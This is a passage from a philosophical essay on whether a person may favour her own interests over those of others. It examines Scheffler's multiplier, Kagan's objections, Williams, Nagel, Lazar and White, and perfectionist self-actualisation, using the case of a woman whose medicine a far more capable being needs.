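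If the being had a higher moral status, her case for putting herself first would be weaker. If its interests counted three times as much as hers, its loss of 200 units would count as 600, which is more than her 500.

Raising *M* also changes how human beings may treat one another, because the same number applies to them. An *M* of 100 would let her refuse the being that stands to lose 5,000 units, but it would also let her save five months of her own life even if a neighbour lost forty years of life as a result. An *M* of 10 has the opposite drawback, because she would have to die to save eleven strangers who each had as much to lose as she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* mentions the worry that no single weight will give acceptable results in every case, and these figures suggest that the worry is justified.

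The problem also arises without any exotic beings. Mulgan describes a well-off woman, whom he calls Affluent, deciding how much to give to Oxfam. She has to keep giving until her loss from giving the next dollar, multiplied by *M*, equals the good Oxfam would do with it. Suppose she reaches that point after giving a tenth of her income, then hears a rumour that Oxfam has become ten times as effective. If it's true, she has to keep giving until her loss from each further dollar is ten times her loss from the last dollar she gave before the rumour. If Oxfam has become a tenth as effective, she may stop much sooner and spend the money on things that matter to her only a tenth as much.

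Mulgan accepts that the facts about Oxfam should make some difference to what Affluent owes, but objects that on Scheffler's view they make far too much, leaving her "so totally a hostage to fortune". A being whose capacity for welfare keeps growing affects her duties in the same way as an increasingly efficient Oxfam.

### Letting the multiplier vary

Since the trouble comes from holding *M* fixed, one might let it rise with the amount at stake. If it rose in exact proportion, the most that Affluent had to give up would stay the same, however much others stood to lose. Mulgan rejects this because Affluent would then have to do as much to spare a stranger a mild headache as to save the world. He favours letting *M* rise more slowly than the stakes. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (Mulgan 1997) develops a prerogative that gives up strict proportionality between values, costs and reasons.

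If *M* is √*L*, for example, it is 10 when others stand to lose 100 units and 100 when they stand to lose 10,000. The largest sacrifice the woman has to make is *L* divided by *M*, which is also √*L*, so it is 10 units in the first case and 100 in the second. A fixed *M* of 10 would have required 1,000 in the second case. With 50 units at stake, she may now refuse until the being would lose more than 2,500, five times the limit under the fixed *M*, but she still has to yield at 5,000.

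A different curve would move that line, but as long as the largest sacrifice she can owe grows without limit, some possible being will have so much at stake that she must sacrifice her life for it. She is safe from all such beings only if what she can owe is capped below 50 units.

Mulgan also applies non-proportionality to how wrong an act is. Suppose Affluent gives enough to save one life when she could have saved ten. On a proportional account, this is ninety per cent as wrong as saving nobody, but on Mulgan's it may be much less wrong. Similarly, if the woman gave the being part of what it needed, she might do only a minor wrong by keeping the rest. This makes the theory less harsh, but it doesn't permit her to keep the rest.

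*M* could instead depend on what the agent would lose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, a person may refuse to suffer a headache only if the benefit to others is less than five times as great, but she may refuse to lose her legs or her life even if the benefit is twenty or thirty times as great. This suits ordinary life much better than a fixed *M*, since it lets her protect her life without also letting her sacrifice her neighbours for something trivial. If *M* is 30 for her life, she may refuse to give it up unless the being would otherwise lose more than 1,500 units.

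But a patient being could get round this by asking for a little at a time. Suppose it gains ten units for every unit she gives up. It can't demand all 50 of her units at once, because its gain of 500 is well below the required 1,500. If it asks for one unit at a time, though, and *M* is only 5 for such a small loss, she has to agree to each request until she has nothing left.

### Caps on what she can owe

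In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether some sacrifices are so great that nobody ever has to make them, however much others stand to lose. He doesn't answer, though he thinks almost anyone who is neither an egoist nor a consequentialist has to face the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests being tortured to death as a possible example. If dying is also such a sacrifice, the woman may keep the medicine however much the being would lose.

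Mulgan doubts that a cap on required sacrifice would help Affluent. He thinks it isn't obvious that there is a financial sacrifice too great to be a duty, and that someone might have to give up most of her wealth if enough depended on it. So any plausible cap would still leave Affluent with very heavy demands. A cap also wouldn't explain why she should give more than Scheffler's formula requires when Oxfam is inefficient. These doubts have less force against a cap that rules out a duty to die, because a person's life is a more natural limit than any sum of money.

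The problem with such a cap is that it applies no matter who would bear the loss. The formula treats one being that would lose 5,000 units the same as a hundred neighbours who would lose 50 each. If she may let the being die to save herself, she may let the neighbours die too, and a million other people with them. Anyone who finds this monstrous, but still thinks she may save herself rather than the being, needs a reason to treat one enormous loss differently from many ordinary ones, and the prerogative doesn't supply one. Kagan notes that the prerogative differs from egoism only if *M* is finite, and a cap in effect makes *M* infinite for any sacrifice above the cap.

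The cap also doesn't protect the woman from losses below it. If she never has to give up more than 45 units at once, a being with enough at stake can still claim 44, which might mean her sight and both her legs. It could then claim more the next day.

A limit on her total sacrifice over a lifetime would prevent that. If the limit were 50 units, Nozick's monster could have at most five loaves worth ten units each to her. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who had reached her limit wouldn't have to spend even a dollar to save a drowning child.

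The entry also describes a more flexible version, in which *M* rises as a person's sacrifices add up. She would still have to save the child, because she would lose so little. She could soon refuse further sacrifices to the being that gains ten units for each one she loses, since *M* would pass 10. But she might not be able to refuse a being that gains a million times what she loses. *M* would have to rise to a million first, and by then she might also be free to let the child drown rather than dirty her clothes.

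A lifetime limit on required sacrifice does little for the woman with the medicine. If the limit is higher than the value of her life, she can still have to give up her life to meet a single request. If it is lower, it already rules out requiring her to die.

### What the prerogative lets people do to one another

Kagan objects that the formula determines what the woman may do to other people as well as what she may keep, because it depends on how much they lose and not on whether she causes the loss.

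Most of us believe that we needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose $10,000 is worth 5 units to the woman and a life is worth 50. Then *M* must be at least 10 if she may keep her money. But an *M* of 10 also lets her kill her rich uncle to inherit $10,000, since he would lose 50 units and she would gain 5. A smaller *M* would protect the uncle, but only by obliging her to pay for the stranger. A restriction on harming would solve the problem, but Scheffler's theory has none. (Kagan also asks what could justify a prerogative of any size, which would remain a fair question even if the numbers worked out.)

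Kagan adds that the formula places no limits on the kind of project a person may pursue. The sadist whom Scheffler used as an objection to the protected zone is therefore a problem for the formula too. It permits him to go on torturing prisoners, provided he gains at least a tenth as much from his work as they lose.

Consequentialists allow killing too, but only when it has the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a view with prerogatives but no restrictions is even more open to the charge of permitting too much than consequentialism is.

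For the woman, this is worse than the example of the uncle suggests, because the being has a prerogative as well. With *M* at 10, it may kill her, at a loss of 50 units, for anything that would bring it 5. A being that gets a thousand units from a loaf of bread will easily find such gains. If it would gain more than 50 units from killing her, it doesn't need the prerogative, because killing her then has the best outcome, and the hybrid theory always permits the act with the best outcome. For the same reason, a passer-by may snatch the medicine from her and give it to the being. So when the being has more at stake, Scheffler's theory permits her to refuse to hand over the medicine but also permits the being to take it by force.

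### A prerogative that excludes harm

Scheffler replied in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", a 1992 essay that he revised for the 1994 edition of his book. He argues first that his formula permits much less harm than Kagan suggests. A person would have to sacrifice a great deal to prevent deaths from starvation in distant countries, but she gives up almost nothing by not sending poisoned food there. So a value of *M* that permits her not to prevent the deaths needn't permit her to cause them.

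He thinks Kagan's example is also misleading about how much the woman would sacrifice. If she keeps $10,000 she already has, she may feel some guilt about the stranger. If she kills her uncle for the same sum, she also faces horror, self-loathing and perhaps prison, and may well end up worse off than if she had let him live. In that case, sparing him involves no overall sacrifice, so the prerogative does not permit her to kill him.

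This reply doesn't cover a killer who feels no remorse and escapes punishment. Scheffler says that a lack of qualms doesn't show that the killing is really in the killer's interest. Mulgan finds this puzzling, because it seems to assume that killing is in itself bad for the killer. He also finds it very odd that the main reason not to kill one's uncle should be that it would be bad for oneself. His criticism seems right, and the reply is even weaker when the killer is a far more capable being, which might feel no shame and which the police might have little chance of arresting.

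Scheffler also considers the worry that people feel this horror of killing only because they have absorbed ordinary morality, and would stop feeling it if they accepted his theory instead. He answers that the horror may come naturally, and that ordinary morality may appeal to us partly because it fits the horror. Even if this is true of human beings, it gives no reason to expect the same feelings in a being with a different nature.

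His other reply is that if people generally killed for profit, the result would be like Hobbes's war of all against all, whereas a general habit of not spending large sums on strangers is nowhere near as bad. But the prerogative applies to one act at a time, and no single killing has those consequences. Scheffler sees the difficulty and suggests judging rules instead of acts, though he doesn't explain in detail how to balance a person's own interests against everyone else's when choosing rules.

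He also discusses a more radical solution, changing the prerogative itself. In the original, "pure-cost" version, only the size of the gains and losses matters. In the "no-harm" version, a person may give her own interests extra weight only if she doesn't harm others in pursuit of a less than optimal outcome. She may then keep her $10,000 and let the stranger die, but she may not kill her uncle.

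Scheffler originally proposed the no-harm version in his 1977 doctoral dissertation. He gave it up because he came to think that any reason for it would also be a reason for full agent-centred restrictions. He finds such restrictions paradoxical, since they forbid a person to commit one murder even when it would prevent five others and make no other difference.

By 1992 Scheffler no longer thought the objection decisive. He argues that rules against harming are easier to teach, absorb and obey than rules that require people to prevent harm, and that they fit our ordinary sense of what a person is responsible for. If morality permits only some ways of favouring oneself, this is a reason not to permit doing so by harming others, but it isn't a reason to think that harming someone is wrong when it has the best outcome.

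Mulgan replies that if these practical considerations are strong enough to justify the no-harm version, they should enter the theory earlier, where they might equally justify a ban on harming people for the greater good. The point about teaching seems to support him, because it is easy to teach people not to kill but much harder to teach them not to kill unless killing would have the best outcome, and most people would be bad at telling when it would.

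Scheffler claims only that there is a rationale for some kind of prerogative and that the prerogative needn't take the pure-cost form. He accepts that a convincing reason for the no-harm version may still be missing. He can't defend that version by its intuitive appeal, because restrictions are intuitively appealing too and he doesn't accept them on that ground. The no-harm version does answer Kagan's example, because it shows that someone can consistently believe in a prerogative, reject restrictions and still forbid murder for money. However, it doesn't adequately explain why harming should be the dividing line.

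When the being has more at stake, the revision leaves the woman worse off. Suppose again that it would lose 400 units without the medicine and she would lose 50. The no-harm version rules out only harms that fall short of the best outcome. The being may therefore take the medicine from her by force, because that produces the best available outcome, but she may not kill the being to keep it, because that produces a worse one. The pure-cost version would have let her fight, since 400 is less than 500. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, defend a prerogative to use force in self-defence, but that would only mean that the stronger of the two gets the medicine. Taking the medicine from her would be wrong only if there were an agent-centred restriction against it.

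## Why one's own projects may count for more

Whatever the right size of the multiplier is, letting the woman use one at all needs a justification. Kagan raised this point in 1984, when he reviewed several attempts to defend a permission to do less than the best. He complained that most moral philosophers assume this permission without defending it. Almost everyone finds it intuitive, but he wanted to know what, if anything, makes the intuition correct.

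A good defence has to explain why the woman may sometimes refuse to do what is best, why at other times she must do it, and why she may still make the sacrifice when she doesn't have to. Arguments that explain one of these often rule out another. The philosopher David Heyd, for example, suggested that morality secures only the minimum that people need to live together. That would let the woman keep her medicine. But as Kagan points out, it would also let her leave a stranger to die when she could save him at no cost, since society would survive even if nobody ever made such rescues.

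### Integrity and ground projects

The English philosopher Bernard Williams attacked utilitarianism in 1973 with the example of George, a chemist who needs work. Someone offers him a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he hates. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian should tell George to take the job, and Williams thinks this is wrong.

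His explanation is that some of a person's projects are commitments around which she has built her life. He later called the deepest of them ground projects, because they give her a reason to go on living. For example, wanting to see her daughter grow up gives a woman a reason to stay alive, whereas a man wants lunch only because he expects to be alive to eat it. Ground projects can centre on another person or a cause, and may even call for self-sacrifice.

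Utilitarians treat George's commitment as one source of satisfaction among many. He must drop it if doing so would produce more satisfaction overall, and that may depend only on the projects other people happen to have. Williams thinks it absurd to ask this of anyone, because it cuts George off from the convictions that make his actions his own, and so attacks his integrity. Williams's objection is not about the misery George would feel in the weapons laboratory, which utilitarians already count.

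Scheffler sets out two replies for the utilitarian. One is that people needn't think about a theory of which acts are right when they decide what to do. If people do more good by following their commitments than by calculating, a utilitarian should want them to follow their commitments. Williams objected that a theory nobody ought to use has lost its point. Scheffler answers on the utilitarian's behalf that a claim can be true even if it would be better for people not to believe it. People who debate whether scientists should pursue nuclear weapons research already assume that some truths may be dangerous to know.

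He leaves that dispute unresolved. But even if the utilitarian is right about it, the woman gains only peace of mind. If utilitarianism is true, she still acts wrongly when she keeps the medicine, even if she never hears of the theory.

The other reply concedes that utilitarianism damages integrity but denies that this is a serious objection. A utilitarian who values integrity will ask George to give up his commitment only when this prevents something worse, such as many other people losing theirs. Williams's argument doesn't explain why George's own integrity should matter more to him than the integrity of those other people. Scheffler concludes that the appeal to integrity needs a deeper rationale.

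The argument also needs some way to exclude bad commitments. Marshall (2025) argues that Williams's objection concerns the authority of a person's own ethical judgements about her projects and relationships, not the strength of her private desires. On this reading, the problem is that George judges the research to be abhorrent, and utilitarians tell him to act as though that judgement in itself gave him no reason to refuse the job.

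This means the objection rests on more than strong feelings, but also that it applies to fewer cases. It covers a woman who keeps the medicine because she judges that she ought to be there for her daughter, but it may not cover one who simply doesn't want to die. It still covers a torturer who sincerely believes in his work, so we need another reason to exclude him.

### The independence of the personal point of view

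Scheffler's own rationale starts from the fact that people care about their projects out of proportion to how much those projects matter from an impartial standpoint. A woman who has spent six years writing a history of her village wants it finished far more than an impartial observer would. He calls this the independence of the personal point of view and describes two ways a moral theory could take account of it.

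The first, the maximization strategy, treats it as a fact about what is good for people. Abandoning the book would be a hardship for its author, so the theory counts that hardship in full. It then requires everyone to do whatever will, roughly, let the most people carry out their plans successfully. Once her hardship is counted, the fact that the book is hers has no further moral significance, even for her.

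The liberation strategy instead treats the same fact as one about how people act and what motivates them. It lets her spend more time on the book than the impartial sum would allow.

Scheffler claims only that liberation is a rational response to the independence of the personal point of view, on one understanding of why that independence matters. He doesn't claim to prove that it is better than maximization, which someone with different moral attitudes could choose. He also admits that this rationale doesn't count against an egoist version of the prerogative, which would always let people do as they liked.

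Kagan thinks even the modest claim fails. He can see the reason for the maximization strategy, since a theory of what is good for people should count the pain of losing a project. But he can't find a reason for the liberation strategy. Morality needn't let people favor their own projects just because they care more about them and usually don't act for the general good. Most people also mind an insult to themselves more than the same insult to a stranger, but nobody concludes from this that they may take revenge.

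He adds that a limited prerogative doesn't give the personal point of view real independence either. The author may care about her book even more than the multiplier allows. Only egoism would leave her completely free to act on what she cares about, so anyone who rejects egoism has to explain why morality should allow her only some of that freedom.

Scheffler offers the beginnings of an answer elsewhere in his book. Consequentialists think moral principles exist mainly to regulate what happens in the world. Defenders of a prerogative reply that morality can regulate what happens only through what people do, so its demands must first of all be reasonable for human beings. On this view, the author's attachment to her book matters because it affects what we can reasonably ask of her.

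This is better than a bare appeal to human nature, but it depends entirely on what counts as reasonable. An impartialist can say it's perfectly reasonable to ask someone to give up a book to save a life.

Kagan suggests two ways to fill the gap, though he isn't sure that either would work. Perhaps a requirement always to promote the good couldn't motivate people the way a genuine moral requirement must. Or perhaps commitments and close relationships are valuable and can't exist unless morality leaves people some freedom. The second suggestion seems more promising, but an impartialist could agree that friendships are valuable and tell people to bring about as much friendship as possible.

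### The would-be pianist

Thomas Nagel, in lectures published in 1980, compared a headache with an ambition to become a first-rate pianist. If a man has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to play the piano well, he has a reason to practise that may be just as strong as his reason to want the headache gone. But other people have little or no reason to care whether he does.

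Nagel calls the man's reason to practise a reason of autonomy. Such reasons come from a person's own desires, commitments and personal ties, and they are agent-relative. When they outweigh the agent-neutral reasons against practising, he may keep practising even if he could do more good doing something else.

Nagel thinks the two cases differ because the pianist adopted his ambition, whereas nobody chooses to dislike pain. Other people can recognise that the ambition gives him reasons, but they can't accept those reasons as their own unless they share his ambition.

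Kagan finds no explanation in Nagel's account of why a person's ambition gives no reason to help to people who don't share it. Even if piano playing would be worthless if nobody cared about it, everyone might have a reason to want a pianist to succeed once he does care. Kagan wonders whether the pianist's choice might matter because he has brought the risk of disappointment on himself, but Nagel doesn't develop that idea.

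The more serious objection is that Nagel can't explain why the pianist may also choose to give up the piano and drive an ambulance. According to Nagel, the pianist may refuse because his reason to practise outweighs his reason to drive. But then, if he chooses the ambulance, he acts against the stronger reason, so a decision that most people would admire is a mistake.

Heyd's view has the opposite problem. He holds that reasons to pursue one's own ends and reasons to promote other people's welfare can't be compared in strength. This explains why the pianist may choose either the piano or the ambulance, but not why he has to stop practising for a minute to phone for help when someone collapses on his doorstep. It's hard to see how reasons that can't be compared become comparable just because one of them gets weaker. Kagan doubts that any coherent account of reasons can avoid both problems.

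One reply is that a reason can justify doing something without making it a mistake not to do it. High pay can justify taking a dangerous job, but someone who turns the job down isn't necessarily making a mistake. If the pianist's ambition works in the same way, it can justify refusing to drive the ambulance without making it a mistake to agree. It would also be too weak to justify ignoring the man on the doorstep. This seems to avoid both problems, but it doesn't explain why a stranger's interests can require the pianist to act when his own can only justify acting.

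### Owning one's interests

The philosopher Seth Lazar appeals to self-ownership, the idea that each person belongs to herself. He argues that because a person's interests are hers, she has special authority over how her own well-being counts in justifying what she does, so it is partly up to her whether it counts for or against an act.

Lazar's view explains the freedom to yield better than Nagel's does. Suppose the woman would lose 50 units without her medicine and a stranger would lose 40. A strict impartialist must say she would be wrong to give it to the stranger, because that makes the outcome worse. On Lazar's view, she may set her own loss aside and save the stranger, though a doctor choosing between them may not set it aside for her.

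It is harder to see how this authority lets her refuse. Being free to count her interests for less doesn't show that she may count them for more, just as a voter's freedom to abstain doesn't allow her to vote more than once. If the being would lose 400 units, her authority over her own 50 doesn't seem to change how much the being's 400 count.

A defender of self-ownership could reply that owning something involves more than being able to give it up. A man who won't let his house be turned into a hospital is saying that the patients may not use it unless he agrees, not that he needs it more than they do. Likewise, the woman can say that her life isn't a resource for meeting the being's needs without claiming that her 50 units count as 400.

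The reply is coherent, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects self-ownership. Godwin rejected it when he said that he held his person in trust for mankind, since a trustee's reluctance to part with property doesn't entitle him to keep it.

### Responsibility for one's own life

A person is autonomous, roughly, when she shapes her life by her own view of what is worth doing. In *The Centrality of One's Own Life*, White (2017) examines two attempts to argue from autonomy that people may favor their own projects. According to the first, an autonomous person needs many morally permissible options. If morality tells her which career to follow, where to live and whether to have children, her life isn't really hers.

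White thinks this is confused. He imagines a student who would love to study literature but decides she ought to become a doctor in a poor rural area. Her choice is hard, but it's still free, because she makes it for reasons she accepts. She would be just as free if she had ruled out literature because it paid badly.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that people need a variety of permissible options to exercise their full capacity for choice, which extends well beyond moral decisions. One might compare a thorough impartialist to the woman in Joseph Raz's example, who spends every waking moment trying to escape a wild beast. White rejects the comparison because a person working out what is impartially best has to think about what things like family, religion and privacy are worth, so morality doesn't crowd those values out of her thoughts. That is a good answer as far as her thoughts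 go, but the student could think hard about the value of literature and still never have an evening free to read any.

White prefers an argument about subjection to other people's wills. If everyone were equally responsible for everyone's well-being, what others owed a man would depend on which aims he adopted. He might need much more help to sail around the world than to take up slam poetry. If he chose to sail without consulting anyone, he would be committing other people's time to a project they might think worthless. White compares this to going to a baseball game assuming, without having asked, that a friend will drive you home across town.

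The man could instead give everyone who might have to help him a say in what he does. But then he would no longer be running his own life. White's solution is for each person to take primary responsibility for how her own life goes. For example, a vegetarian whose friends all eat meat might put up with lousy meals at the restaurants they like, instead of expecting them to rearrange their evenings around a cause they don't believe in. Since other people are responsible for their own lives in the same way, she may concentrate on hers.

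This is different from giving her own interests extra weight. Suppose she is queuing at a cinema next to a stranger who can barely afford a ticket. On Scheffler's view, she may buy herself popcorn instead of paying for him because she may count her own enjoyment for more than his. On White's view, she needn't compare them, because paying for his ticket isn't her responsibility. White argues that extra weight alone doesn't solve the problem, since what she owed would still depend on the aims other people chose.

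Following Kant, he thinks that she must still make other people's well-being one of her aims, but that she has discretion about when and how to pursue it. In an extreme case, such as a child drowning in front of her, doing nothing would call into question whether she had adopted that aim at all.

The main weakness of this argument is that it applies only to demands that vary with people's chosen aims, and a demand can be heavy without varying that way. For example, if everyone had to give half their income to provide food and medicine for people without them, what each person owed wouldn't depend on whether anyone preferred sailing to poetry.

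Taxpayers have no discretion about their taxes and still run their own lives, which answers the objection White could make that such a rule leaves her no discretion. He also says that the point of the discretion isn't to make helping others less burdensome. So his argument is much stronger against requiring her to serve other people's projects than against requiring her to meet their basic needs.

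### When the other party would gain more

None of these arguments gives the being a stronger claim just because it is cleverer than the woman. Scheffler and Nagel let her put herself first only until the being has enough at stake, because both compare the size of its claim with hers. Williams, Lazar and White instead rely on her relation to her own life, which is the same whoever wants her medicine.

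Scheffler's view compares a person's losses with those of others because of its multiplier. The fact he starts with, that people care more about their own projects than an impartial observer would, doesn't depend on that comparison. A woman writing a history of her village cares about it just as much whether the one who needs her time is a neighbour or a being with a thousand years to live. But if Scheffler dropped the multiplier to protect her from the being, he would need another way to keep his view from becoming egoism. His rationale also suggests that not every being would have a prerogative. If engineers built one that cared about its own projects only as much as an impartial observer would, it would have no independent point of view to protect, though its losses would still count against hers.

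On Nagel's view, her reason to help depends largely on what the being would gain. If it wants her help with an enormous symphony, its ambition gives her little or no reason to help, however much it wants to succeed. If it's in terrible pain, she has a strong reason to relieve it. Kagan notes that this view would make morality less demanding only by excluding the fulfillment of people's ambitions from the general good. A consequentialist could accept that exclusion and still require everyone to promote the rest of the general good.

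Nagel's test also does little to justify the woman in putting herself first in the medicine case. People rarely adopt the wish to stay alive the way the pianist adopted his ambition, so the being's wish to live also gives her a reason to help it. And if its designers gave it all its desires, it may not have chosen any of them. By the same test, even its wish to write symphonies might then give everyone a reason to help.

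Williams objects to asking people to treat their deepest commitments as items in a sum, and the objection applies however large the other items are. If anything, it is more pressing when one party is a being with vast projects, because those projects could determine almost everything the woman does.

But Williams doesn't think that commitments always come first. In another of his examples, Jim, a traveller in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, though he denies that we can find this out just by asking the utilitarian's questions. So a great enough loss to others can override a person's commitments, but Williams gives no rule for telling when it does.

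A ground project can also be a reason to yield. If the woman has devoted her life to getting rid of malaria, and the being would do it sooner than she could, her own commitment gives her a reason to hand over the medicine.

Self-ownership doesn't weaken as the being's gain grows, just as a man doesn't lose his house because someone else would enjoy it more. But owners do sometimes have to give way in emergencies, as when a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin to stay alive. This exception seems to depend heavily on how little the owner loses. It's much less clear that the hiker may take the owner's only coat and leave him to freeze, even if the hiker is younger and has more years ahead. If the exception is limited in this way, the woman may keep her medicine.

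White's argument is the most useful against a being that claims to know better. He points out that we ordinarily think people have considerable discretion over their own bodies and minds, even when others are better judges of what is good for them. So even if the being were an excellent judge of which lives are worth leading, that would give it no authority over the woman's life.

The being didn't choose to be ill, so White's argument about chosen aims does little to support refusing it medicine. She has to rely instead on her discretion about when to help. Declining to die for a stranger, even one with a thousand years to lose, doesn't show a lack of care for other people's well-being, as walking past a drowning child does. White's view therefore probably permits her to refuse.

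### Whether the intuition is mistaken

At the end of his review, Kagan raises the possibility that nobody will ever find a good defence of the permission. In that case, he says, we may have to accept that "it is not consequentialism, but our intuition, that is in error".

The intuition may well be biased, because the people who have it also benefit from it. Even White, who defends a version of the permission, thinks this gives us grounds for suspicion. The woman with the medicine is not a neutral judge of whether she may keep it. The fact that nearly everyone agrees with her doesn't remove the suspicion, since nearly everyone would like the same permission.

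However, Kagan's conclusion depends on whether a defence can be found, and he was writing before Lazar and White. Lazar explains why people may yield as well as refuse, which was the main thing missing from Nagel's account. White explains why one person's ambitions don't automatically make demands on everyone else, without assuming that people may do whatever comes naturally to them. Both accounts leave gaps, particularly when the other party's survival is at stake, but they make the permission look less like a prejudice than it did in 1984.

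The requirement to always do what is best needs a defence too. Scheffler thinks consequentialists' best defence is that moral principles should regulate what happens in the world as rationally as possible. Someone who thinks that morality must first make reasonable demands on people has no obvious reason to accept this, and Kagan's review doesn't give one. So even if every argument for the permission failed, it wouldn't follow that the woman had to give up her medicine. But if an impartialist asked why her forty years should count for more than the being's thousand, her only answer would be that she felt sure they did.

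## Self-actualisation as a ground for preferring oneself

The woman would have a better answer if her forty years held something that no other being could have in her place. Defenders of self-actualisation think they do. Self-actualisation means developing and exercising one's own capacities through one's own activity, and they consider this a large part of what makes a life good. On their view, even if the being writes far better history than she does, she can become a historian only by doing the work herself.

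### From Aristotle to Gewirth

Aristotle discussed the idea in the fourth century BC, long before the word existed. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asked whether a person should love himself most. He thought people use "self-lover" as an insult because they have in mind someone who grabs more than his share of money, honours and bodily pleasures. But he argued that a man who always tries to act well also takes the best thing there is for himself, because he gratifies his reason, which Aristotle regarded as each person's truest self. He concluded that a good man should love himself but a wicked man should not, because following his passions harms him and his neighbours.

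In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill treated self-development as the development of a person's own character. He compared human nature to a tree, which has to grow according to its inward forces, and contrasted it with a machine built from a model. He thought that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make choices. Someone who lets the world choose her plan of life, he wrote, needs only an ape's power of imitation.

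The American psychologist Abraham Maslow (1943), in *A Theory of Human Motivation*, borrowed the term "self-actualization" from Kurt Goldstein and used it for the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. He thought this desire usually emerges once people have enough food, safety, love and esteem, so that a musician who has all of these but never plays will grow restless. Maslow's theory describes what people want, so it doesn't show that anyone may put this desire before other people's needs.

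The philosopher David Norton made the idea an ethical one again in *Personal Destinies* (1976). He held that each person is born with a potential excellence of her own, which he called her *daimon*. Reason's review, *The Ethics of Self-Actualization*, quotes his doctrine that everyone is "obliged to know and live the truth to his daimon". The blog post *David L. Norton's Personal Destinies* (2011) describes his image for this, taken from hollow clay busts of the Greek semi-deity Silenus. People had to break the clay to see the golden figurine inside.

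Alan Gewirth, another American philosopher, distinguished two kinds of self-fulfilment in a 1998 book. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, one is satisfying one's deepest desires and the other is making the best of oneself. A woman whose deepest desire is to win every quarrel with her neighbour, and who wins them all, has the first kind but may lack the second because she has neglected her talents. Gewirth wanted an ideal of self-fulfilment that would fit a universal morality and distinguish morally good people from bad ones.

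These writers disagree about what a person realises in self-actualisation. Aristotle thinks it is the capacity to reason, which all human beings share, while Norton thinks it is something unique to each person. Maslow's answer depends on what the person feels driven to become, and Gewirth's depends on which of the person's capacities are worth developing.

### The argument in steps

None of them was defending a woman against a more capable being, but their shared idea suggests an argument that she could use:

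1. A being's good lies in exercising its own capacities.
2. Only its own activity can achieve this.
3. Another being's greater achievement therefore can't replace it.
4. So each being has a reason to pursue its own good that doesn't derive from the total amount of value in the world.

Step 1 is a form of perfectionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists hold that some activities and relationships are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. Some perfectionists derive these goods from human nature, while others simply list goods such as friendship, knowledge and the experience of beauty. Anyone who thinks that only pleasure, or only getting what one wants, is good will reject step 1, because on those views playing the piano is good for the pianist only if he enjoys it or wants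 to do it.

The step also needs a way to tell good capacities from bad ones. People have a capacity for forging banknotes, and some have a gift for cruelty. Aristotle would exclude these because they don't belong to a life that reason governs, and Gewirth because they conflict with morality. Excluding them deals with the torturer who caused trouble for Scheffler and Williams, since the capacity he realises isn't worth realising. But the argument then relies on a prior judgement about which activities are worthwhile, and a more capable being might deny that village history is one of them.

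Step 2 is the most secure. Nobody can practise the piano for someone else, and a person doesn't learn to solve problems if a friend solves them all for her. Kant concluded that we can't have a duty to promote other people's perfection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we can still provide the conditions in which others develop themselves. Medicine is one of those conditions. The woman can't compose the being's symphonies, but she can keep it alive to compose them, so step 2 doesn't make her sacrifice pointless.

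An example from Mill supports step 3. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people, even the rather stunted people of his own time, for automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try law cases and even say prayers. His reason was that it matters what sort of people do the work as well as what work gets done. This is convincing about automatons, which on Mill's description have no lives to make anything of. It is less clear what he should say about exchanging the woman for a being that would develop itself more fully than she ever could, because the being's development would continue after hers ended.

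However, an irreplaceable good can still be outweighed. A child who drowns can't be replaced, but a lifeguard who can reach either one child or two should usually swim to the two. The being's flourishing is also as irreplaceable as the woman's. If it dies, her history of the village won't make up for its unwritten symphonies. Step 3 shows that one of them will suffer an irreplaceable loss, but not which of them it should be.

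Step 4 therefore doesn't follow from the other three and needs its own argument. Mill accepted something like the first three, but he would have rejected the fourth because he treated utility as the final standard for all ethical questions.

### Aristotle's curve

In *The Ethics of Self-Concern*, the British philosopher John Cottingham (1991) tries to justify preferring oneself. He starts from the eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price's remark that it is right for a person to keep a means of enjoyment for himself when a stranger would get no more out of it. Utilitarianism permits people to look after themselves only while doing so serves the general good. Cottingham thinks this permission is far too unstable and misses the sense in which a person's life is her own.

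He contrasts two views of generosity. In much Christian ethics he finds the view that giving more is always better, so the graph of goodness against generosity is a straight line and the best person gives up everything. For Aristotle, the graph is a curve with a peak in the middle. A miser is at the bottom on one side, and someone who sells all he has to feed the poor is past the peak on the other side. On Aristotle's view, moderate concern for oneself is part of being good.

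How much the curve helps the woman depends on where its peak is. Cottingham says that a person may prefer herself even when her neighbour would gain appreciably more, though not indefinitely more, and that she should certainly give up her leisure when the neighbour's house is on fire. This is much like Scheffler's multiplier with no number assigned. Cottingham also points out that the curve describes lasting traits of character, not single acts, so Aristotle can still praise a soldier who dies to save his comrades. The curve therefore gives the woman a reason not to become someone who always gives way, but it doesn't settle what she should do with one dose of medicine.

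The appeal to self-actualisation may also prove too much. Many perfectionists believe in duties to oneself, such as duties to develop one's talents and, except in extreme circumstances, not to destroy one's capacity for a good life. If the woman has such duties, she may be *required* to keep the medicine, and giving it away would be wrong rather than heroic. Nagel's account of the pianist had a similar problem. A perfectionist could reply that saving another life is an extreme circumstance that lifts the duty. That seems reasonable, but then her permission to choose comes from the exception and not from the value of actualising herself.

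### Excellence as a goal that everyone shares

The philosopher Thomas Hurka is the main modern defender of perfectionism, and his version shows most clearly how someone can accept steps 1 and 2 and reject step 4. In his encyclopedia entry "Perfectionism" (2021), Hurka distinguishes egoistic versions of the theory from versions that give us as basic a reason to promote other people's perfection as our own. In his 1993 book, also called *Perfectionism*, he argues for a version of the second kind, in which everyone has the same goal, the greatest development of all human beings at all times.

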